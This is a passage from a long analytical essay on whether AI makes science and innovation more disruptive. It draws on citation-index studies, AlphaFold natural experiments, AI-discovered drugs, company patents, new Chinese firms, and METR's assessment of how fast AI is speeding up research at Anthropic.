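ChatGPT did not exist in 2021. Some authors may have used earlier software, but the estimate for that year must mostly have identified people who happened to write in a standard, formulaic style. By 2024 it identified both those people and users of language models. The change from negative to positive may therefore be a comparison between two different groups. Yan and Ni argue that the sharp change after 2022 points to AI, and they found no similar shift before then.

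The study counted citations over 12, 18 and 24 months instead of the usual five years. A paper may have only three citations by then. The main analysis leaves out nk, so a paper with three citations can score only −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1, and one author's decision to cite an older source can move it from one value to the next. Papers with no citations have no score. Averaging over millions of observations reduces the random error, but it can't show how papers are cited later. Many people who cite a paper within a year had already planned their own projects when it came out, so their citations are weak evidence that it replaced an older approach.

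Changes in how people cite could also produce the positive link. Suppose ten later papers cite an article and seven of them also cite at least one of its sources. Without nk, the score is (3 − 7)/10, or −0.4. If a language model had suggested less familiar sources for the same article, and only three of the ten later papers cited any of them, the score would be 0.4, although the discovery was the same. If the model had invented some of the references, other papers would be unlikely to cite them, which would be a milder form of the problem with papers that have no recorded sources.

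The later authors may use AI too. If it leads them to cite one recent paper and leave out the older work behind it, ni rises and nj falls. Yan and Ni's method removes any change that affects all papers from the same year equally, but not one that is stronger around AI-assisted papers, which could happen if most of their readers also write with AI. AI could also help authors explain the background to their work more clearly, so that later authors cite the explanation instead of the original sources.

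AI may really have made some of the research more original, but the study provides little evidence of how. Before 2023, papers with more AI-like text drew on a much wider range of fields than other papers. By 2024, this link was only about a third as strong. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help authors combine ideas from nearby sources in new ways. They say that their results don't establish cause and effect, and that the index doesn't measure the content or lasting importance of ideas.

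Researchers could test whether unusual references explain the result by comparing how often the sources listed in AI-assisted papers and in other papers are cited overall. If the positive link remained after adjusting for any difference, and after five years of citations, it would be harder to dismiss.

### Why novel papers can still be sustaining

Studies of novelty measure whether a paper contains something new, not whether it replaces anything. In *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025) studied about three million papers published between 2000 and 2022 in 80 fields. They counted a paper as novel if, for example, its title or abstract introduced a word, phrase or combination of words that at least one later paper reused. They also measured how much its text differed from that of the most similar earlier paper. They measured impact by the number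 of citations and by whether the paper was among the most cited in its field and year.

Overall, AI-assisted papers did better on novelty and impact. The benefits were strong in research on drug targets and genetic diagnosis, and weak in industrial engineering and design automation. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that AI helps most in fields where knowledge is fragmented and connections are hard for people to find. They followed this working paper with a 2026 article in *Research Policy*.

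An earlier study of neural networks in the health sciences (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2022) found that the technology made papers more likely to be highly cited, but not necessarily more novel. The two results are compatible, since the later study covers many more fields and methods.

Higher novelty is also consistent with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers lie closer together. If a hundred teams each train an image-recognition model on a different disease, each paper may contain a new combination of words, but they all use the same approach. This resembles the experiment in which AI made individual stories more novel but more similar to one another. A new combination of words can also describe a small improvement. The first paper to apply a known algorithm to a particular tumour would count as novel even if it didn't change how doctors treat that tumour.

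Counting new words only if later papers reuse them excludes misspellings and ideas that nobody noticed, but it may favour AI. More people write about a fashionable subject, so any new phrase in it is more likely to be reused. Measuring semantic distance avoids that problem, but a paper may look distant from earlier work in a medical field just because it uses terms from computer science.

### Opposite trends in economics papers and AI patents

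AI does not seem to have a simple effect on the disruption index that appears wherever people develop or use it. Two studies listed in the inventory by Wu and colleagues point in opposite directions. A 2023 article by Wu and others in the *Journal of Informetrics* found that economics papers related to machine learning were more disruptive than other economics papers, and that the gap widened after 2010. Cao and Cai (2026) studied AI patents from 1976 to 2020 and found that disruptiveness had declined over the past two decades in nearly every branch of AI.

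The economics papers mostly bring a method into the field from outside, while the patents protect inventions in AI itself. An economist who adopts the method may cite the paper that introduced it to economics but not the computer science behind it. This raises that paper's score, even if the method only makes existing forecasts more accurate. An AI patent often improves a technology that other companies are also improving, so later patents are more likely to cite it together with its predecessors.

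Research papers about AI show a third pattern. Tang and colleagues (2024) examined 646,100 of them and found that disruptiveness fell from 1950 until 2014, then rose as deep learning spread. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced many earlier ways of recognising speech and images, so the rise in the index matches what people in the field would say happened. The patents don't show the same rise, perhaps because citation practices differ. Patent applicants cite earlier inventions partly to show how theirs differs, and patent examiners add citations of their own.

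### What citations can show about kinds of progress

Important discoveries tend to score higher on the disruption index. According to Park and colleagues, papers that won a Nobel Prize average 0.131, compared with 0.040 for all papers. Among patents, a set of landmark inventions averages 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents. But these averages are little help in judging a single paper. The 2023 study included about 972,000 papers with a perfect score, while the largest set of Nobel papers in the inventory has only 712. Even if every Nobel paper had a perfect score, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of the papers that do.

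The index can also miss a new paradigm, because paradigms are rarely set out in a single paper. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg published the first paper on a new kind of quantum mechanics. Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed its mathematics in a second paper, and all three men extended it in a third. If later physicists cited the three papers together, the second and third would score low because they were cited alongside their sources, even though all three papers helped to replace an older theory. An AI system that produced a new theory over a series of linked papers could likewise appear only to consolidate earlier work.

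Citation data are better at showing which topics researchers work on and whether they build on one another's results. Two large studies that detected AI in different ways both found that AI-assisted work is concentrated in relatively few areas. This is moderately good evidence that AI, as scientists have mostly used it so far, favours subjects with plenty of data, many of them well established. It is much weaker evidence that AI has reduced the number of disruptive discoveries, because a few exceptional papers would hardly change the average position of hundreds of thousands of papers.

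Better evidence will take time because the usual five-year citation count won't be complete until 2028 for papers from 2023, or until 2031 for papers from 2026, and AI will have changed again by then. Waiting also won't solve the problem of selection. To address it, researchers need cases in which AI suddenly became useful for some topics and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the scientists studying them. The release of AlphaFold's protein structures is one such case.

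## Natural experiments in biology, drugs and companies

When a new tool arrives suddenly and helps with some topics much more than others, economists can treat its release as a natural experiment. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers a year on topics the tool doesn't help with and 100 on topics it helps with a lot. Three years after the release, they publish 1,100 and 132 a year, increases of 10% and 32%. Since 1.32/1.10 is 1.2, the tool seems to have raised research on the topics it helps with by 20% relative to the others.

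This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a rise in funding. It also avoids comparing scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't. But it assumes that research on both groups would have grown at the same rate without the tool. Similar growth before the release makes that assumption more believable but can't prove it. The method also measures only the difference between the groups, so the 20% could include papers that scientists would otherwise have written about the first group of topics.

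Economists have used versions of this method to study biologists, patents and new companies. The studies of biologists and patents measure how far people move from familiar subjects, which is not disruption in the paradigm sense. The evidence on new companies is about disruption in the market sense, but it covers only the first stage.

### AlphaFold and proteins without a known structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted structures at once, and a year later it had released over 200 million.

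Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, reasoned that a prediction adds little when scientists already know a protein's structure. Using a curated database of about 570,000 proteins, they compared research from 2017 to 2024 on the 8% that had an experimental structure before the release with research on the rest. They excluded papers that reported structures.

Research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at about the same rate before the release. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how the economists counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the difference had reached 35% to 40%. The relative increase for the whole period was smaller, at 7% to 17%, when the economists also counted a protein as solved if scientists knew the structure of a broadly similar one.

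The change in what biologists study is smaller than these percentages suggest. Before the release, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, but there were so many more unsolved proteins that the two groups received roughly equal shares of the research. From an even split, a 20% relative rise would give unsolved proteins about 55% of the papers, and a 40% rise about 58%.

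Andrea Pauli's team knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea. The discovery was a sustaining innovation because it extended existing biology, even though the protein was unfamiliar.

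Hill and Stein used citations to check whether AlphaFold had caused the shift. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved ones did. That fits their explanation, but only about 2% of all the protein papers cited AlphaFold. Even if every citing paper on unsolved proteins existed only because of AlphaFold, removing them would reduce research on those proteins by only 2% or 3%. Most of the shift must therefore come from scientists who used the predictions without citing them, later work that built on theirs, or some other cause.

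Scientists may use AlphaFold without citing it, since they often look up a structure without mentioning where they found it. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a group that studies innovation policy, estimates that 218,000 articles use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Its larger figure of 550,000 linked publications includes indirect links, so it measures AlphaFold's fame better than its effect on research.

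As a second check, Hill and Stein compared short unsolved proteins on either side of 15 amino acids, the minimum length for a prediction in DeepMind's database. Research on those with predictions rose about 14-fold relative to the others, but the sample was small, and the plausible range for 2024 alone is 2-fold to 200-fold. The result supports the direction of the main finding but is too imprecise to confirm its size.

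### Why structural biologists still run experiments

Hill and Stein found no decline in experiments recorded in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures determined by experiment, after computers became able to predict such structures. A decline might have been expected, but scientists kept starting new projects, and leading journals kept publishing them.

This is partly because AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers may need its shape when attached to a drug or another protein. The predictions also contain errors. In a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place.

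Many structural biologists don't trust the predictions enough to skip experimental validation. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is critical of AI companies, quotes a survey by Hill and Stein on this question. In it, 29% said they never trusted predictions that much, 42% said usually not, and only 6% said always or most of the time. Habit may also keep biologists doing experiments, since people who have spent decades learning how to do them have reasons to continue.

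But AlphaFold has changed how researchers determine protein structures. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the pattern of scattered rays. This is much easier if they can start from a model of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used such a model for just under half of the crystal structures that had no measurable similarity to a known structure. After its release, that share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the reported starting models for proteins without a close relative of known structure.

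AlphaFold makes it easier to determine the structures of unfamiliar proteins experimentally, but its predictions also reduce the need to do so. We need data to tell which effect is stronger.

### More experiments on familiar proteins

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied about 530,000 proteins and found that AlphaFold drew experiments towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. They measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence, and checked whether experiments increased more where this share was higher. The table gives the estimated difference between a protein with a share of 100% and one with a share of zero.

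| Experimental structures | Change after AlphaFold |
|---|---|
| All | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| New shapes of a known protein | +41% |
| Proteins attached to a biologically relevant molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| New kinds of fold | −62% |

These figures are larger than the differences between typical proteins, because few proteins have no coverage and average coverage is 87%. The difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins was 14% for all structures and 21% for further structures of already solved proteins.

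The number of proteins whose structures scientists solved for the first time did not increase after AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans estimate that it fell by 31%, but when they tested earlier years, they found that part of the decline had begun before AlphaFold. The newly solved proteins were also more often similar to ones already solved.

This fits Gans's earlier model, which predicts that AI encourages scientists to consolidate what they know. However, the unadjusted counts don't show a general shift back to familiar areas. Additional structures of already-solved proteins in the most isolated parts of the protein map rose from 10.0% to 13.2% of all structures. Total experiments also rose most among the proteins that AlphaFold covered least well.

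Mohnen and Gans had good reason to adjust the counts, because electron microscopes were improving over the same years. Better microscopes made it easier to study large proteins and proteins in cell membranes, which AlphaFold tends to cover less well, so without an adjustment the microscopes' effect could hide AlphaFold's. The finding that AlphaFold narrowed research therefore depends on how completely the adjustment separates the two effects.

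The two studies can both be right because they follow different people. Hill and Stein counted papers by biologists who use protein structures, while Mohnen and Gans counted structures made by experimenters. A predicted structure for an unfamiliar protein gives biologists something to work with, but it gives experimenters less reason to determine the structure themselves. AI could therefore broaden the research that uses a kind of data while narrowing the research that produces it.

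That narrowing could affect later AI systems, which will be trained on the new structures. Experiments on different shapes and attached molecules should help, because they supply information that AlphaFold 2 lacked. But a model trained on few examples of new kinds of fold may stay unreliable on them, and scientists would have fewer chances to discover where it fails.

Another 2026 study, by Qian, found that structural biologists moved away from the best-predicted proteins, especially those whose structures few other scientists needed. This seems to contradict the rise in experiments on well-covered proteins. Mohnen and Gans point out that Qian compared very confident predictions with the rest and found a fall in X-ray work, whereas they measured a gradual increase in coverage across several methods. Across the field, Hill and Stein found that the average confidence score of the proteins people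 solved fell by only one point, compared with a usual spread of more than ten.

Gabriel Cavalli studied academic groups that were already trying to predict protein structures when the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. According to Hill and Stein's summary of the study, groups led by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. This may make those groups better at using AI, but Hill and Stein don't say whether the groups' research became more or less novel.

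### From protein structures to drugs

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so people hoped that AlphaFold would reveal many new targets. Hill and Stein studied an early stage of drug discovery, when researchers test whether small molecules attach to a protein, and found no significant shift in testing towards previously unsolved proteins by 2024. The estimate is uncertain, and the public database they used omits the many tests that companies never publish. The blog post on AlphaFold reports that a later version of their study found slightly more patents mentioning these proteins from 2025, which could be the start of a delayed effect.

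The history of HIV drugs shows why knowing a protein's structure may not be enough. Researchers first established that the virus needs the enzyme HIV-1 protease to reproduce. Structural biologists solved the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to block it, and American regulators approved the first such drug in 1995. The emergency made this process unusually fast. For most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted, nobody has taken the first step of showing that blocking the protein would help a patient.

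An American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them, so a shortage of possible targets is unlikely to be the explanation. Limited understanding of how proteins cause disease is probably a bigger constraint, and AlphaFold may be easing it indirectly. By 2024, relative to solved proteins, research linking unsolved proteins to disease had risen much more than research on their basic functions.

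How much AI helps a drug company also depends on how novel the drug is. Bowen Lou and Lynn Wu (2021) used patents and job advertisements to measure drug companies' ability to use AI. They found that AI helped companies discover candidates for laboratory testing, especially drugs of medium chemical novelty. It helped less with close copies of existing drugs, where there is little to search for, and with entirely new drugs, where there is little relevant data.

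This is some of the most direct evidence that AI's help depends on novelty, and it suggests that AI helps most with moderately novel molecules, rather than helping steadily less as novelty increases. But chemical novelty is different from disruption, because a molecule with fairly familiar chemistry could replace the standard treatment for a disease, while a very unusual one could work no better than existing treatments. The study also came out before researchers had AlphaFold's predictions or capable language models, either of which could have changed the level of novelty at which AI helps most.

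Bazzichi and colleagues cite Lou and Wu, as well as Matteo Tranchero (2024), for the finding that companies gain more from AI when their experts can filter out false leads. Suppose a model produces 100 leads, of which 10 are real, and a company can test 20. If it picks at random, it will find two real ones on average. If its experts can reject 60 of the false leads without losing any real ones, 40 remain, and testing 20 of those will find five on average. Tranchero's leads came from statistical studies of genes, so the finding is about predictions from data in general, not only AI.

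The experts' advantage may be smallest where the science is newest, because they have less experience to judge by. That would make it harder to use AI for disruptive work, even if the right idea were among the model's suggestions. A company could compensate by testing more leads, but only if tests were cheap.

### Results in patients

Clinical trials are the hardest test of whether AI has improved drug discovery, and few AI-discovered drugs have got far enough through them to tell. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 that had completed first-stage trials by the end of 2023 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In second-stage trials, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal.

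First-stage trials mainly test safety, and second-stage trials test whether the drug works. The difference would make sense if AI helped chemists design better molecules but didn't help biologists much in choosing the right protein to target. The difference could also be chance, since there are only ten second-stage results.

A faster search for a drug can still end in failure. The British company Exscientia reported making and testing only 163 molecules to find its cancer drug EXS21546, whereas chemists often need thousands (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026, *AI and Productivity*). The company stopped developing the drug in 2023, after concluding that a dose both effective and safe would be hard to find.

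Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a more encouraging case. It is also more novel, because AI helped choose the drug's target as well as the molecule. In a 2025 trial of 71 people with a lung-scarring disease, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger trials could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

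Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib got further, succeeding in final-stage trials in December 2025. Chemists relied heavily on physics simulations to design it, so whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition. Its target was already known, and doctors already had a drug that acts on it. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug whose discovery is generally credited to AI.

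Drug approvals are a slow measure of progress because developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years. The drugs now finishing trials reflect the AI of several years ago, and today's models will have little effect on approvals before the 2030s unless trials get faster.

### What AI did to company patents

Patents provide results sooner. Acharya and colleagues studied 2,600 publicly listed American companies, which filed about 791,000 successful patent applications between 2011 and 2021. They used software installation records to find when each company first installed an AI product, such as Google's TensorFlow. They then compared the patents of the 518 companies that did so, before and after adoption, with those of companies that had not yet adopted AI.

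By this comparison, companies filed about 19% more patents three years after adopting AI than they would have without it. Their patents also received more citations. The companies employed more inventors, but output per inventor and output per dollar of research spending each rose by about 18%.

To see what kind of work this was, the economists looked at what each patent cited. They defined a company's existing knowledge as its own patents and everything its patents had cited over roughly the previous five years. They called a new patent exploitative if at least 80% of its citations came from that knowledge, and explorative if at least 80% came from outside it. A patent with ten citations would be exploitative if eight were to existing knowledge, explorative if two were, and neither if five were.

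After three years, the measure of exploitative patents had risen by 17% and the measure of explorative patents by 21%. The two increases were similar in size, but only the exploitative one was clear when the economists traced the effect year by year. They conclude that AI shifts companies towards work that builds on what they already know.

Neither measure corresponds to disruption in the paradigm sense. Explorative patents are new to the company but may not be new to the world. If a carmaker began filing ordinary battery patents, they would count as explorative even if battery makers had used the same designs for years. A company that replaced its own technology might cite many of its earlier patents and so appear to be exploiting them.

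Acharya and colleagues also report that patents became 22% more original, meaning that they cited a wider range of fields, and 13% more distant from the company's earlier work. These increases may arise partly because years without patents count as zero. For example, a company that files patents in six years out of ten, always with an originality of 0.5, has an average of 0.30. If AI led it to file in seven years instead, its average would rise to 0.35, a 17% increase, even though no patent had become more original.

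A larger problem is that companies chose when to install AI. A new research director might buy AI software and also make many other improvements. To address this, the economists used companies' past hiring from universities that were strong in AI before 2010. Such hiring made companies more likely to adopt AI later, and most of the results remained. But these companies may also have hired better programmers and statisticians, who could have raised patenting without the AI products.

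Adopters' total factor productivity rose by an estimated 9% relative to other companies', partly because the others' productivity fell. Acharya and colleagues calculate that this added about 0.6% to productivity across the economy in a typical year, about as much as Acemoglu expected AI to add over a decade. This was before ChatGPT, and the software mostly found patterns in data. Such a large effect from those tools would be surprising, so some of the gain probably came from other changes at the same companies.

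Tania Babina and colleagues (2024), who studied sales and products as well as patents, found that American companies that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they introduced more new products. New products are better evidence of progress than patents, since customers have to want them. But an established company's new product is often an improved version of an old one or is meant for its existing customers, which would make it a sustaining innovation.

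### Whether new companies or established ones gain

Disruption in the market sense requires a newcomer to start with neglected or new customers and later take an established company's market. Babina and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because growth from AI was concentrated among larger companies. Large companies have more data and can afford more specialists, so they could use AI to defend their position. Acharya and colleagues, however, found that the benefits for patenting were no greater at larger companies. They studied only listed companies, so even the smaller ones were mostly well established.

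General language models may favour newcomers more than earlier AI did, because one person can use them to write software, draft contracts and plan marketing. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with records of more than 12 million companies registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and treated a cell as strong in AI if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They compared strong cells with other cells in the same city before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

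Strong cells gained about five more new companies per quarter. Nationwide, this came to around 51,000 companies a quarter, or 6% of all new ones. The whole increase came from small companies, with less than one million yuan (about $140,000) in registered capital, while fewer large companies started. More founders were starting their first company, and founding teams were smaller. The increase was greatest in services such as retail and online platforms, while new manufacturing and construction companies became slightly less common.

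China ended most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT appeared, so the surge may reflect business districts with AI companies recovering faster than other parts of the same city. Cai and colleagues have some evidence against this, because cells with many patents in other technologies did not show a similar surge. But ChatGPT was never officially available in China, and Chinese alternatives took months to reach the public, so an immediate effect would be surprising.

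Some of the change may also be in the size of companies rather than their number. Repeat founders started smaller companies after ChatGPT's release. If AI lets a founder begin with less money, a company that would once have registered as large may now register as small. This saves the founder money but doesn't mean that a new competitor has appeared.

Most new companies never threaten an established one. A new online shop, for example, may sell the same goods to the same people as thousands of others and close within a year. The Chinese study records which companies entered the market, but it doesn't record which survived, whom they served or whose customers they took. AI may have made entry, the first stage of market disruption, easier, but the study has no data on the later stages.

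Ojomo, of the Clayton Christensen Institute, expects the later stages to follow, with AI displacing established ways of working in the same way that small steel mills took over the main markets of large steelmakers. The small mills began in the 1960s with cheap reinforcing bars, which the large companies were happy to stop making, and moved into beams and then sheet steel as the quality of their steel improved.

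The comparison may hold for ways of working but fail for companies. If a law firm started drafting contracts with AI, its old method would disappear, but the firm might keep all its clients. The small mills succeeded partly because their rivals had little reason to fight for the cheapest products, whereas established companies are not ignoring AI. Google, one of the largest, makes one of the tools Ojomo mentions. Ojomo's examples also come from technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how often a cheap, limited product wins the main market.

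Economists could test the prediction by following companies founded since 2022 for about ten years. They would check whether AI-based companies started with neglected customers, moved up to more demanding ones and took sales from established companies more often than other newcomers did. If established companies mostly bought or copied the newcomers, AI could completely change an industry's products and methods while the same companies continued to lead it.

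## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Acceleration should show up first in AI research. An AI researcher can change a training program in the morning and often learn by evening whether a small model has improved, while drug designers wait years for results in patients. Nearly all the work happens on computers, and researchers get the best tools first, including their companies' unreleased models.

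AI researchers still run short of computing power, or compute, because a large training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. They also need to judge well which ideas to use that compute on. One Anthropic researcher, quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, reported being held up only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

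Most of the evidence is about how fast AI models improve, regardless of why. Only studies of where the gains come from provide much evidence about disruption in the sense of a paradigm shift.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on computing, staffing and the test scores of released and unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

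The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A single test can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all. A doubled pace means the score rises by twice as many points a year, not that the models are twice as useful. The estimates in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on METR's assessment.

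| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR suggests that including other developers lowers the figure because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who left out the unreleased models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

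METR had to infer AI's share of the acceleration because it couldn't observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

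Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it said this information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

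### Whether a training method explains the jump

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its scores began rising about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Few people credited AI assistants for OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough.

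Epoch AI also found that several measures of AI capability accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the best models from all companies should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist doesn't see that in the data.

But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic didn't use the method on a large scale until some time later. METR also saw internal evidence that the public hasn't, and still thought AI was the main cause by October 2026. A single change of method should bend the trend once, whereas AI assistance should keep speeding up progress as the assistants improve, at other companies as well as Anthropic.

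Pretraining loss could help to separate them. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss over time, after OpenAI had published its own. If loss kept falling at its old rate while test scores accelerated, reinforcement learning would be the more likely source of the acceleration. But AI might have helped people do the reinforcement learning, so the comparison wouldn't fully explain why progress sped up.

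### How much of the credit belongs to compute

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company also uses compute for research experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute to test their extra ideas. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

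software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would multiply progress by 1.46 (2^0.55), and the extra compute alone by 1.37 (2^0.45). Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents gives AI 55% and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

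Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then taking AI away would also remove the gain from that compute, and METR's figure could be right. Tadepalli instead estimates how much AI would have achieved with a fixed supply of chips, which is more useful to a university laboratory with a fixed budget. His figures also assume that extra compute doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more. If it does, Anthropic would have bought less of it, and AI's share would be larger.

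AI research depended heavily on compute before AI agents wrote much code. In *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson estimated how much capital and scientists each contribute to new ideas in deep learning, using two computer-vision tasks. Capital, mainly computing equipment, contributed a notably larger share than it does in traditional research. The researchers saw this as good for growth, because an economy can accumulate computers faster than it can train scientists. If other fields adopted deep learning and came to resemble AI research, investment could speed up their progress too, but that progress would depend more on who can afford the equipment. The estimates come from computer vision, so the exact shares may not apply to language models.

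The role of compute also affects what METR's finding implies about bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without faster growth in compute, which would rule out the strongest bottleneck models. That conclusion holds only if growth in research compute didn't speed up, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

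In the models of explosive growth, the outcome depends largely on whether better AI keeps increasing research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. One year of faster progress can't show whether it will. Davidson considers an accelerating feedback loop more likely than he did before the assessment, but far from inevitable.

### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the progress

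Anthropic's own figures sound much more dramatic than METR's. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Code is an input to research, and its volume is a poor measure of its value. An engineer who once wrote a short script to test an idea might now ask Claude for ten versions, a set of automatic checks and a display of the results. This produces much more code even if nine of the versions are useless. Some of the extra code may be valuable, and some may be longer than necessary. Earlier in 2026, when the increase in code was still eightfold, Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, according to the news site tokenfeed. In a survey, 130 employees estimated the gain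 at about fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even an AI that wrote perfect code would speed up only part of AI research. If programming took half of a researcher's time and the other steps took as long as before, programming 45 times as fast would make the whole job only 1.96 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to ask how much faster researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

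1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If training compute keeps its old pace, progress from methods has to triple for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and research compute doesn't change, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times.
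3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. This brings her rough estimate to ten times.

On these assumptions, a tenfold gain in effective labour produces only a twofold gain in progress. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to the tenfold figure but only weakly supports it. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. The calculation also leaves out possible growth in research compute. If compute tripled along with labour, the second step would need only three times the labour, since the square root of 3 × 3 is also 3.

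Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures research more directly by estimating the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The percentage also doesn't measure how much progress that work produced. It would overstate Claude's contribution if Claude led routine work while people led the parts that determined a project's success, and understate it if Claude took over work that had been delaying everything else.

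### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

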